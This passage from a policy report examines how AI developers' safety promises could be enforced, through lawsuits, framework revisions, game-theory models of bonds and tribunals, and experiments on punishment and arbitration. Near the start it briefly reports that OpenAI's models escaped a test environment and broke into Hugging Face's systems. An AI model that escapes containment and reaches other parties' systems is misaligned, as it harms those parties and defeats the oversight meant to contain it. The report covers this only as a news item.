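OpenAI may well have been right about what its drafters meant, but it had written the rule, interpreted it, run the tests and judged the result, so nobody else had checked any step of its defence. An outside decision-maker could have settled the meaning of one sentence fairly quickly. The California Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

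The same office did act over a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI told CBS News it looked forward to providing the information.

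Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

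The case was only weeks old in early December, so it does not yet show how a court will treat a safety promise. It does show that an authority with legal powers can demand evidence that campaigners can only request. Another developer would gain little from it directly, because the suit treats OpenAI's promises as statements that may have misled the public, and any order would be based on California law rather than on a duty OpenAI owed to its rivals.

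### Refusing, signing in part and resigning

In July 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign the European Union's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the EU AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act itself.

xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The code allowed this because its chapters are separate, which probably kept xAI inside the safety rules when an all-or-nothing text would have lost it. The drawback is that "signatory" now means different things for different companies.

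Other parties are better off when a company openly refuses to sign than when it signs and then goes silent. Meta's competitors knew from the start that the code did not cover Meta, but a company that relied on the Seoul list of signatories would have been wrong about eight of the twenty.

Resignations have been less common. The best-known ones were from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaign groups and places few binding duties on its members. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left in 2020 and cited costs. Later that year the digital rights group Access Now resigned because it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Resignation puts pressure on the remaining members only if they need the one who leaves. Access Now's departure did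 the companies very little harm and left the partnership with one fewer critic of them.

### How developers rewrite their own promises

Developers rarely have to leave their commitments, because they can change them. The most prominent change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not adequately safeguard a dangerous model. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

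Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Amodei has since used similar reasoning to call for a legal mandate. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and if each will pause only when it has a comfortable lead, nobody will pause in a close race. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead developers to weaken their standards together. A pledge to pause is also worth most when rivals are close behind, but the new version no longer requires a pause in that situation. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it recently delayed pre-training, but nobody could have enforced that delay.

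Other clauses, like the Anthropic provision that Mengesha discusses, let a developer lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

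These conditions are sensible, but the company that wants the relief decides whether it has met them, and it may know little about what its rival has done. In the Gemini case, it took five months for the public to learn whether a government body had tested a publicly available model. If developer A wrongly believes that developer B has trained past a checkpoint without safeguards, A may lower its own safeguards, and B can then cite A's conduct as a reason to do the same. Both would have followed their published policies.

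Readers often can't tell from a developer's announcement which promises it has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, the share falls to just under half of all changes.

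Zhu also checked whether a reader of the developer's own account would learn of each change and its direction. For 64 per cent of the changes covered by such an account, the reader would not, and for 30 per cent the account gave no hint of the change. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how fast a model accelerates AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

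Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes, 56 of which weakened existing commitments and 4 of which strengthened them. The company explained at length the main change, the loosening of its unilateral promises, but its account did not mention 27 of the 86, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that normally publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not publish one for this revision.

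Claude language models did most of Zhu's coding, following Zhu's instructions, and no second person checked it independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well on which way a commitment had changed but much less on whether the developer had announced the change. The finding that existing commitments mostly weakened is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that were unannounced.

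Both California and the European Union require developers to account for revisions. California's SB 53 requires the new text and a justification within thirty days of a material change, but a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it altered. Zhu found no drop in silent changes after the law took effect, but with only three revisions before that date and five after it, the analysis could easily have missed a modest improvement. An agreement that only requires each company to follow "its own framework" would have the same gap, since B could rewrite the relevant promise before A noticed that B was breaking it.

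## Game theory on agreements without an outside enforcer

In most disputes over AI safety promises so far, nobody could order the company to comply, so a promise held only as long as keeping it suited the company. An agreement can sometimes last without an enforcer. Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest, and they have worked out fairly exactly when this can happen.

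### Patience and detection

This example involves only developers A and B, leaving C out for now. In each round, perhaps a few months long, each developer either complies or secretly trains past the checkpoint. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both breach, each gets 1. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Breaching gives a developer a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both breach than if they both comply.

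If there were only one round, both would breach. With many rounds, A can threaten to stop complying for good once it catches B. The weight of that threat depends on B's discount factor, d, which is the value to B today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Write T for the temptation payoff (5), R for the payoff when both comply (3) and P for the payoff when both breach (1). Complying forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If A discovers a breach after one round, B gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good for B when

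d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For A and B, the right-hand side is 2/4, so the threat works if B values next round's payoffs at least half as much as this round's.

Secrecy raises the bar. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, B collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If discovery takes four rounds, d has to be at least 0.84.

A patient developer may still put little weight on later rounds because it doubts there will be many. Suppose B's discount factor is 0.95, but each round also carries a 15 per cent chance that the race ends, after which A's threats no longer matter. The effective factor is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If discovery takes three rounds, the factor cubed is about 0.53, and the threat still deters B. If it takes four, the fourth power is about 0.43, and B does better by breaching. Without the risk of the race ending,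 the threat would deter B even if discovery took 13 rounds.

Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A and B each expect the other to breach, breaching is the best reply for both, however patient they are.

### Bonds and hostages

A and B can rescue the agreement by putting money at stake. Before the first round, B deposits a bond with a neutral holder, and it loses the bond when someone discovers a breach. In the four-round case, breaching is worth about 1.6 payoff units more to B than complying, measured from the start of the breach. The bond has to be larger than that, because B loses it only after four rounds and only if the race is still going. Dividing 1.6 by 0.43 gives a bond of about 3.7 units, or slightly more than B earns in one round of compliance. In general the smallest sufficient bond is

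[(T − R) − dᵏ(T − P)] / [dᵏ(1 − d)].

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which the threat alone works | dᵏ at the effective factor of 0.81 | Smallest bond that deters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | None |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | None |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.53 | None |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 16.7 |

The required bond, shown in the last column, rises quickly as detection slows. Complying forever is worth 15.6 units to B, so at six rounds the bond would have to exceed everything B can expect from the agreement, and B would be foolish to sign. A bond can therefore make up for a short delay in detection but not a long one. Embedded evaluators might reveal breaches one round sooner, which would have the same effect as the 3.7-unit bond.

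In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson discussed a broader version of this idea, in which trading partners support a promise by giving each other hostages. A hostage here is anything valuable that a party loses if it breaks the promise, such as a specialised factory that is useless without the other party's business. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, because a holder who would profit from keeping it has a reason to falsely claim a breach.

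If A receives B's bond after a breach, A gains from accusing B falsely. If the money goes to a charity, A may not spend its own money on proving a real breach. A sensible compromise would pay A's costs out of the bond and send the rest elsewhere. Somebody must also decide whether B has lost the bond, and the holder needs clear instructions on whose decision to accept. Otherwise, the parties will dispute who gets the money instead of whether B breached the agreement.

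### Punishment when the evidence is unreliable

So far A has always judged correctly whether B complied. In the disputed test, A sees only a signal, which might come from a breach or from a faulty measurement. Green and Porter studied the same problem among firms in a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up, but each sees only its own output and the market price. A low price may mean that another firm overproduced or that demand fell.

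In their model the firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. Firms are deterred from cheating if the trigger and the length of the price war are set so that the extra profit from overproducing is no greater than the expected loss from making a war more likely. Price wars then happen even though nobody has cheated and the firms know that weak demand caused the low price. They have to carry out the price war anyway, because if they always excused a low price, a firm could safely overproduce.

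False alarms therefore reduce the value of a self-enforcing agreement, and the loss can be large. Suppose that in each round there is a 10 per cent chance that a faulty test falsely implicates A or B, and that the agreement then ends permanently. At the effective factor of 0.81, complying is worth 12.5 units instead of 15.6. Having no agreement is worth 5.2, so false alarms remove about 30 per cent of what the agreement adds. An adjudicator who caught nine in ten of these errors would bring the value of complying back to about 15.2.

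Adjudication also helps by letting the parties penalise one member alone. Green and Porter assume that firms cannot do this, because they all sell at the same price and a price war hits every firm. If a ruling names B as the violator, A and C can penalise B and keep the agreement with each other.

However, a hearing takes time. If A discovers a breach after two rounds and the tribunal needs two more, B profits for four rounds before any punishment, and the threat no longer deters it. This is the best theoretical argument for making B stop training while the case is open. A short provisional stop, which lapses unless the tribunal finds a serious case to answer, would limit the harm to B from a false accusation.

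### A judge who cannot compel anyone

A tribunal might seem pointless if it can't force B to obey. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show how such a judge could still matter. Their model is based on medieval merchants who met strangers at fairs, were unlikely to meet them again and had no state to enforce their contracts. It works like this:

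1. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A cheated merchant can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it paid for the check beforehand.
4. The judge hears the case and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records a refusal permanently.

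Merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a merchant who cheats pays the judgment to stay in the market, even though nobody can force them to.

The award must cost a cheat at least as much as it gained by cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining. But it cannot cost more than the cheat's future trade is worth, or the cheat will refuse to pay and leave. If honest trade earns 1 per round and the check costs Q, that future trade is worth (1 − Q)d/(1 − d). The range of workable awards can be wide. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the check costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. Honest trade still survives if d is at least 0.9.

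The Champagne fairs inspired the model and are its most famous supposed example, but they are poor evidence that this happened. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public authorities enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and the Church also offered courts. The model remains logically sound, but it shows only that a judge without coercive power could work.

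The model would need two changes to fit AI developers. First, Milgrom and colleagues' merchants cannot keep track of many strangers, whereas A, B and C know one another well. A and C instead lack information about what happens inside B, so the judge would have to spend less effort on keeping records and more on investigating. Second, developers trade little with each other, so A has little business to withhold from B. Cloud providers, insurers, investors and large customers could penalise B for not paying a judgment, and there are enough of them to make a central record useful. But a cloud provider may keep serving B for the revenue. Milgrom and colleagues recognise that a merchant will hesitate to boycott a profitable partner, and their model solves this by punishing anyone who ignores a boycott, but an agreement between three developers could not punish their customers in this way.

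The judge may also be dishonest. In an extension of the model, the judge threatens to report an honest merchant falsely unless the merchant pays a bribe. The threat can fail because a merchant who pays once expects further demands, so it refuses and takes its business away. The paper's preliminary view is that the harder case is a judge who takes money from a cheat to hide an unpaid judgment. An evaluator who depends on B's fees faces the same temptation, and A would see nothing wrong in the record.

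### The temptation to forgive

A's threat to end the agreement for good has another weakness. If A carries it out after B breaches, A gets 1 in every round instead of 3. B can propose that they forget the breach and start again, and A gains by accepting. If B expects A to accept, the threat won't deter B from breaching.

Two parties can avoid this problem by making the punishment benefit the punisher. After a breach, B may return to the agreement only after a round in which it complies while A does not. B gets 0 in that round and A gets 5, so A has no reason to waive the punishment. If A discovers breaches after one round, this is enough to deter B, because B gains 2 now and gives up 3 next round, which is worth about 2.4 to it today.

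Letting A train past the checkpoint to compensate for B's breach would defeat the purpose of a safety agreement. Ending the agreement is hardly better, because both developers would then be free to do what they had agreed was dangerous. Most models of repeated games leave out this danger because their players care only about their own payoffs. A payment from B, or an extra pause for B while A continues under the usual safeguards, would punish the breach without adding to the risk.

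Forfeiture is also harder to waive when an outsider holds the bond. If a tribunal decides whether B's deposit goes to a public fund, A has no say in the decision, so B cannot bargain with A to avoid the penalty once the breach is reported. B could still persuade A not to report it.

Mengesha's proposed registry of if-then plans, backed by forfeitable bonds, has this feature because a public authority would run it. The plans would be time-stamped and in a standard format, so that others could compare them and see what each filer intended to do. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the rules for auditing the plans. Filers with better plans might receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts, while those with poor plans would face closer audits.

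In the model, the published plans could help A and B expect each other to comply, and the bonds would give each a reason to do so. The weak point is that filers write their own triggers. If B loses money only when it ignores a trigger it declared, B will prefer a trigger that is vague or very unlikely to be met. The rewards for good plans are meant to counter this, but they work only if the panel can recognise a bad plan that looks thorough. Mengesha accepts that organisations may file detailed plans that they lack the means or intention to carry out, and that regulated companies may capture the choice of scenarios. The proposal does not specify the size of the bond or who decides when a filer forfeits it. The figures for A and B suggest that the size should depend heavily on how quickly an auditor would notice a failure to act.

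### Small or shallow agreements

Adding parties creates a new problem, because a developer can leave or refuse to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines this problem for countries that share a resource such as the atmosphere. In both of the paper's models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

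Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through an example in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each benefits from everyone's cuts but pays for its own, and each further unit costs more than the last. Countries that join the agreement choose the cuts that are best for the group, while each country outside it chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

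| Members, out of ten | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the agreement has three members, each outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 by joining as the fourth, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members cut less, because they have fewer members to benefit. Cutting less is in their own interest, so they will do it, but the penalty is too mild to hold a large group together.

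This result is less gloomy than it looks for AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. Under the same assumptions, the stable agreement has three members whenever there are at least three countries. If A, B and C were the only developers, all three could sign and obtain the whole gain. With six developers, the number that signed the White House Accord, three would sign and obtain 32 per cent of the gain. Even the agreement among three is fragile, because the third member does exactly as well outside as inside. The number three also depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. Under other formulas that Barrett tried, the stable number was two, none, or anything from none to everyone.

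The comparison with pollution also understates a developer's incentive to stay out of an agreement. A country that stays out gets cleaner air at the members' expense, but a developer that stays out gets a safer industry and can also take the members' customers. On the other hand, no court can force states to pay, whereas companies may be able to sign a contract that a court will enforce. Barrett's result therefore applies most directly to pledges.

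In a later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that when penalties are weak, negotiators can write either a demanding agreement for a few parties or an undemanding one that everybody signs. Full membership and perfect compliance may therefore show only that the agreement requires little. The White House Accord fits the second pattern because it does not require its six signatories to wait for one another, although political haste could explain its content just as well.

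The article also points out that the largest breach a party has reason to commit is to behave as though it had never joined. A penalty strong enough to keep parties from leaving will therefore deter smaller breaches too, but penalties for breach deter little if a party can avoid them by resigning. A, B and C should settle the terms of exit before they negotiate fines.

Barrett's example of a penalty that works is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. The threat was credible largely because production would otherwise have moved to those countries, so members had their own reasons to carry it out. AI developers could look for a similar benefit to reserve for members of their agreement, if competition law allows it. Safety information is a poor choice because withholding it from outsiders makes their models more dangerous.

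### What a race does to the assumptions

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that repetition cannot sustain cooperation in AI development, because it requires patient players, endless rounds and perfectly observable actions. The paper is preliminary, single-authored and written with AI assistance. Its requirements are too strict, since Green and Porter's cartel survives with poor information, and A and B's agreement can survive a 15 per cent chance of ending in every round. Three other assumptions are less likely to hold in a race.

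The first is that every round offers the same temptation. A developer close to a decisive breakthrough might gain far more from one round of secret training than it could in any earlier round. At the effective factor of 0.81, B will breach if a single round offers it more than about 11.4 units, even if A discovers the breach after that round. If both foresee such a round, they expect the agreement to collapse then, so they have less to lose by breaking it in the round before, and so on back towards the present.

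The second condition is that the players are stable. Green and Porter's model requires an industry that changes little over time, so that firms can predict each other's behaviour. In AI, a new developer may appear, an investor may replace a cautious chief executive, or one party may buy another. Each newcomer may value the future differently, and even without newcomers, A cannot observe B's discount factor. If B's directors privately believe that the race will be over within a year, they may see little reason to comply, even if they say the same things in public as everyone else.

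The third is that the loser can still punish the winner. A's threat works because it lowers B's payoff from 3 to 1. If B's breach gives it enough of a lead to get 2 even after A stops cooperating, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the agreement fails once a breach stays hidden for two rounds. If B still gets 3, the right-hand side is 1 and no amount of patience is enough. A bond deposited in advance is more robust, because A doesn't have to be strong enough to collect it. It can still fail if the lead is worth more than B could have deposited. The parties would then need a way to stop the training before the lead becomes decisive.

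## Experiments on punishment, arbitration and leaving a group

The calculations for A and B assume that each developer considers only its own payoff and expects its rival to do the same. Experiments with real money can test this assumption, because the experimenter sets the incentives and observes what people do. Participants usually cooperate more than the assumption implies, and many will pay to punish someone who cheats even when they gain nothing from it. However, they sometimes punish the wrong people, and cooperation can collapse when nobody knows where the danger begins.

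### Promises, fines and both together

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared promises without penalties, penalties without promises, and the two combined. Students played in groups of eight. In each round, each student divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the shared investment, but self-interested players would put in 64.

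Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the results for students with 25 tokens each, including those of a later treatment in which groups could set their own fines:

| Treatment | Share of the maximum return | Share after fees and fines | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines only | 39% | Gain wiped out | – |
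| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% | – |
| Group agreed its own plan and fines | 93% | About 90% | 4% |
| Group declined to agree its own plan and fines | 56% | – | 42% |

Talking helped, although it should have changed nothing because no one could hold the students to their promises. They learned only the group's total after each round, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit, and this was often enough. Talking worked less well when there was more to gain from cheating. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each got close to the maximum and broke 5 per cent of their promises, compared with 13 per cent when members had 25 tokens.

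In the treatments with fines, a student could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. Students fined each other so often that the cost cancelled the benefit. A few of those who had been fined retaliated by fining students with low investments, whom they suspected of having fined them. Fines did far more good after a single discussion, probably because the students then had a shared idea of what deserved a fine.

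The groups that set their own fines did best, but the fines may not fully explain why. Four of six groups chose to have an agreement, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. All of them had also played earlier versions of the game. The result still gives A, B and C some reason to negotiate their own penalties rather than copy a standard list.

Ostrom adds that the students did not use the threat of permanently ending cooperation after one breach, although much of the theory relies on it. This is encouraging for a safety agreement, where carrying out that threat would itself be dangerous.

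### Paying to punish

A threat to punish is weak if the person making it would do better by forgiving. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people carry out such threats when they have nothing to gain. In the experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or invest them in a project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. If all four invested everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a student who kept all 20 while the others invested everything earned 44.

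The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds they saw what each group member had contributed and could buy punishment points against one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. One point cost the buyer 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others got new partners every round.

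| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Everyone knew which round was the last, so a selfish player would neither punish nor fear punishment in it. Yet when punishment was available, 82.5 per cent of students in the groups that stayed together contributed everything in that round. Without punishment, 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended. Students also punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which reduced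 their earnings for that round by about two-thirds.

Fehr and Gächter attribute this largely to anger at free riders, which makes the threat of punishment credible. Anger may do less to make a company's threats credible. A's engineers may be furious with B, but A's directors have to justify the cost of a lawsuit or a boycott to investors. A duty to act on a proven breach, written into the agreement, could partly replace anger in making the threat credible.

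The students also had perfect evidence, since the computer showed them every contribution. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) ran a similar game in which players received unreliable information about what others had given. Players still punished each other, even when the information was worthless. When it contained more than a little error, punishment failed to sustain high cooperation and left the groups worse off. This game is much closer to the dispute over B's test. If A and C can penalise B based on a doubtful evaluation, they may well do so, and B will learn that complying doesn't protect it from penalties. The parties should therefore pay for a reliable way to establish the facts before they argue over the size of the fines.

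### Punishing those who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods games of this kind with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some of the latter, punishing high contributors was enough to cancel the benefit of having punishment. People punished high contributors more in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

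*Who punishes*, a later reanalysis of the same data, reports more encouraging results. Across all the cities together, people who contributed more were less likely to be punished and received smaller punishments. Contributing more did not lead to more punishment in any city, though the two had no significant relationship in Riyadh and Muscat. So when punishment failed, it was usually because it did not distinguish well between cooperators and free riders, which still weakens deterrence.

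Sixteen places are too few to separate the effect of law from other differences between countries, and nobody has shown that AI companies behave like the participants in any of them. But the experiments show a risk in letting members penalise one another directly. Once A has accused B, B has a motive to accuse A, whatever A has done. A tribunal or evaluator that screens accusations before anyone is penalised would make retaliation harder. It could also make a member pay the costs of a bad-faith complaint, although too large a charge would discourage honest complaints as well.

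### Choosing between a group with sanctions and one without

Nobody could leave their group in the experiments above. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let 84 students choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Both groups played a contribution game, but in one, members could also spend money to punish or reward each other after seeing the contributions. The students could see how people in both groups were doing.

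At first only about a third of the students chose the group with sanctions. By the end more than nine in ten belonged to it, and they contributed nearly everything they had. In the other group contributions fell to almost nothing. Many students who switched to the group with sanctions raised their contributions at once, including some who had been free riding.

This experiment is the most encouraging for a voluntary agreement, because it suggests that enforcement can attract members once they see the results. If the results are public, A, B and C might therefore start with a small group and let others see how it works.

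However, the design leaves out the main attraction of staying outside a safety agreement. Each group shared only its own contributions, so the free riders soon had only other free riders to benefit from. A developer outside an agreement would gain from the members' restraint, as the outsiders do in Barrett's model. It could also endanger the members, which the students in the group without sanctions could not do to the other group. The migration into the sanctioning group is therefore weak evidence that developers would join an agreement.

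The students could also change groups freely every round, but the experiment isn't evidence for or against long notice periods or other barriers to exit. Free movement was safe there because leaving brought no lasting advantage. If one round outside had given a student a permanent lead over the others, more students might have left.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied 400 students in groups of ten. Each group had to contribute enough to a common fund to prevent a catastrophe. The students could announce what they intended to give, but the announcements were not binding. Some groups knew that 150 contributions were needed, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200. The experiment also varied whether the students knew how much money a catastrophe would cost them.

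Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation. Groups that were uncertain about the threshold contributed so little that catastrophe was virtually certain, although everyone would have been better off if they had all contributed.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe costs each of ten players 15 euros and a contribution costs 1 euro. If the threshold is 150 euros and the others have given 149, the last contribution saves its giver 15 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 euros, one more contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, so a selfish player keeps the euro, even though contributing it would be worth 1.50 euros to the group as a whole.

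Mengesha applies this finding to AI safety policies, since developers disagree about what level of risk is unacceptable and can't see how others would respond. In that account, cooperation fails because people who are unsure of one another stop expecting joint action. But the failure seems to have an additional cause, because the player in the example would keep the euro even knowing exactly what the others will do. Publishing response plans in Mengesha's proposed registry would therefore help developers predict each other, but it would not restore the incentive to hold back when the point of danger is unknown. The forfeitable bonds in the same proposal might restore it, because they make a loss certain once a stated trigger is reached.

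However carefully A, B and C word their checkpoint, they will still be uncertain at what level of ability a model becomes catastrophic. But they can choose a precise checkpoint, such as a score on a named test under stated conditions, and penalise anyone who trains past it without certified safeguards. Each developer then faces a known penalty at a known point, even though the true danger may lie earlier or later. If the checkpoint is vague, such as "significant cyber capability", they are also uncertain about when the rule applies. Each developer can then reason that a little more training probably won't cross the line, and may be right about its own small step.

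A developer may train its model to score just below a precise threshold, and a fixed test goes out of date. A panel could revise the test at set intervals, as long as it is always clear which version is in force.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold might lie. Cooperation remained poor until the range was quite narrow, then recovered sharply. If the same holds for AI, progress in measuring dangerous capabilities may do little for cooperation until the measurements are good enough for developers to agree roughly where the threshold is.

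### Giving the mediator the power to decide

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, tested binding mediation on real disputes at a community mediation centre, where the parties were mostly private individuals. They randomly assigned a few dozen cases to ordinary mediation or to one of two forms of mediation-arbitration. If the talks failed, the mediator would become the arbitrator in one form, while someone who had not attended the mediation would arbitrate in the other. Observers recorded how the parties and mediators behaved.

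When the mediator might go on to decide the case, people were less hostile and did more to solve the problem than in ordinary mediation. Cases with a separate arbitrator fell in between. People probably behaved better because they wanted to impress whoever might rule on their case, but the same motive could make them hide their weaknesses. Neighbours who quarrel over noise have few secrets that matter, so we can't tell from the experiment how far B would hold back its training records.

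Other research examines whether the prospect of a ruling makes people less willing to compromise. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992) had pairs bargain repeatedly over a number that one wanted high and the other low. Pairs that failed to agree earned nothing in some rounds, while in others an arbitration procedure picked the number for them. The experimenters kept the spread of likely awards the same across procedures to make the comparison fair.

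Pairs were much more likely to fail to agree when arbitration was available, and more likely to fail when awards were easier to predict. Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal, produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration, although it is supposed to push the parties towards reasonable offers.

Hearing costs help explain this. Suppose A expects a tribunal to order B to pay 33 million dollars, while B expects 28 million. If hearings are free, A won't accept less than 33 million and B won't offer more than 28 million, so they go to the tribunal. If a hearing costs each side 5 million, both would prefer any settlement between 28 and 33 million. An unpredictable award also makes both sides more willing to settle when they dislike risk.

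This is an argument against binding mediation, since a cheap and certain ruling at the end of the talks gives the parties less reason to settle. But it applies less to AI developers than to the bargaining pairs. Without arbitration, both members of a pair lost everything if they failed to agree, whereas B may keep training if its talks with A fail. B then has little reason to settle, and the prospect of a ruling might give it one. A short provisional stop during the talks would strengthen that reason.

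Clear checkpoints and consistent rulings help developers to comply, but they also make awards more predictable, and in the experiment predictable awards produced more disputes. A, B and C should probably still choose clarity, because preventing breaches matters more to them than settling every case. They can discourage needless hearings by charging the loser more of the cost.

Reversing the order of the two stages might reduce B's fear of disclosure. In arbitration-mediation, the third party first hears the case and seals a ruling in an envelope, then mediates, and opens the envelope only if the parties fail to settle. B could speak more freely in the mediation because nothing it said there could change the ruling. Conlon, Moon and Ng (2002), in *Putting the Cart Before the Horse*, compared the two orders in a role-playing experiment. Participants who began with arbitration settled more often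 during mediation, and their settlements had a higher joint value. The drawback is that every dispute needs a full hearing, including those the parties would have settled quickly.

On this evidence, binding mediation suits disputes where speed matters and the parties have little to hide, such as who should pay for a second test. A separate arbitrator or a sealed ruling looks safer for an accusation that depends on secret training records. All of these options require a valid agreement to be bound, which is a question of law.

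### From students to AI companies

Few experiments directly test enforcement between AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and AI companies. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. The sessions had facilitators but no controlled treatments, so they don't show whether a tribunal or a bond would have helped.

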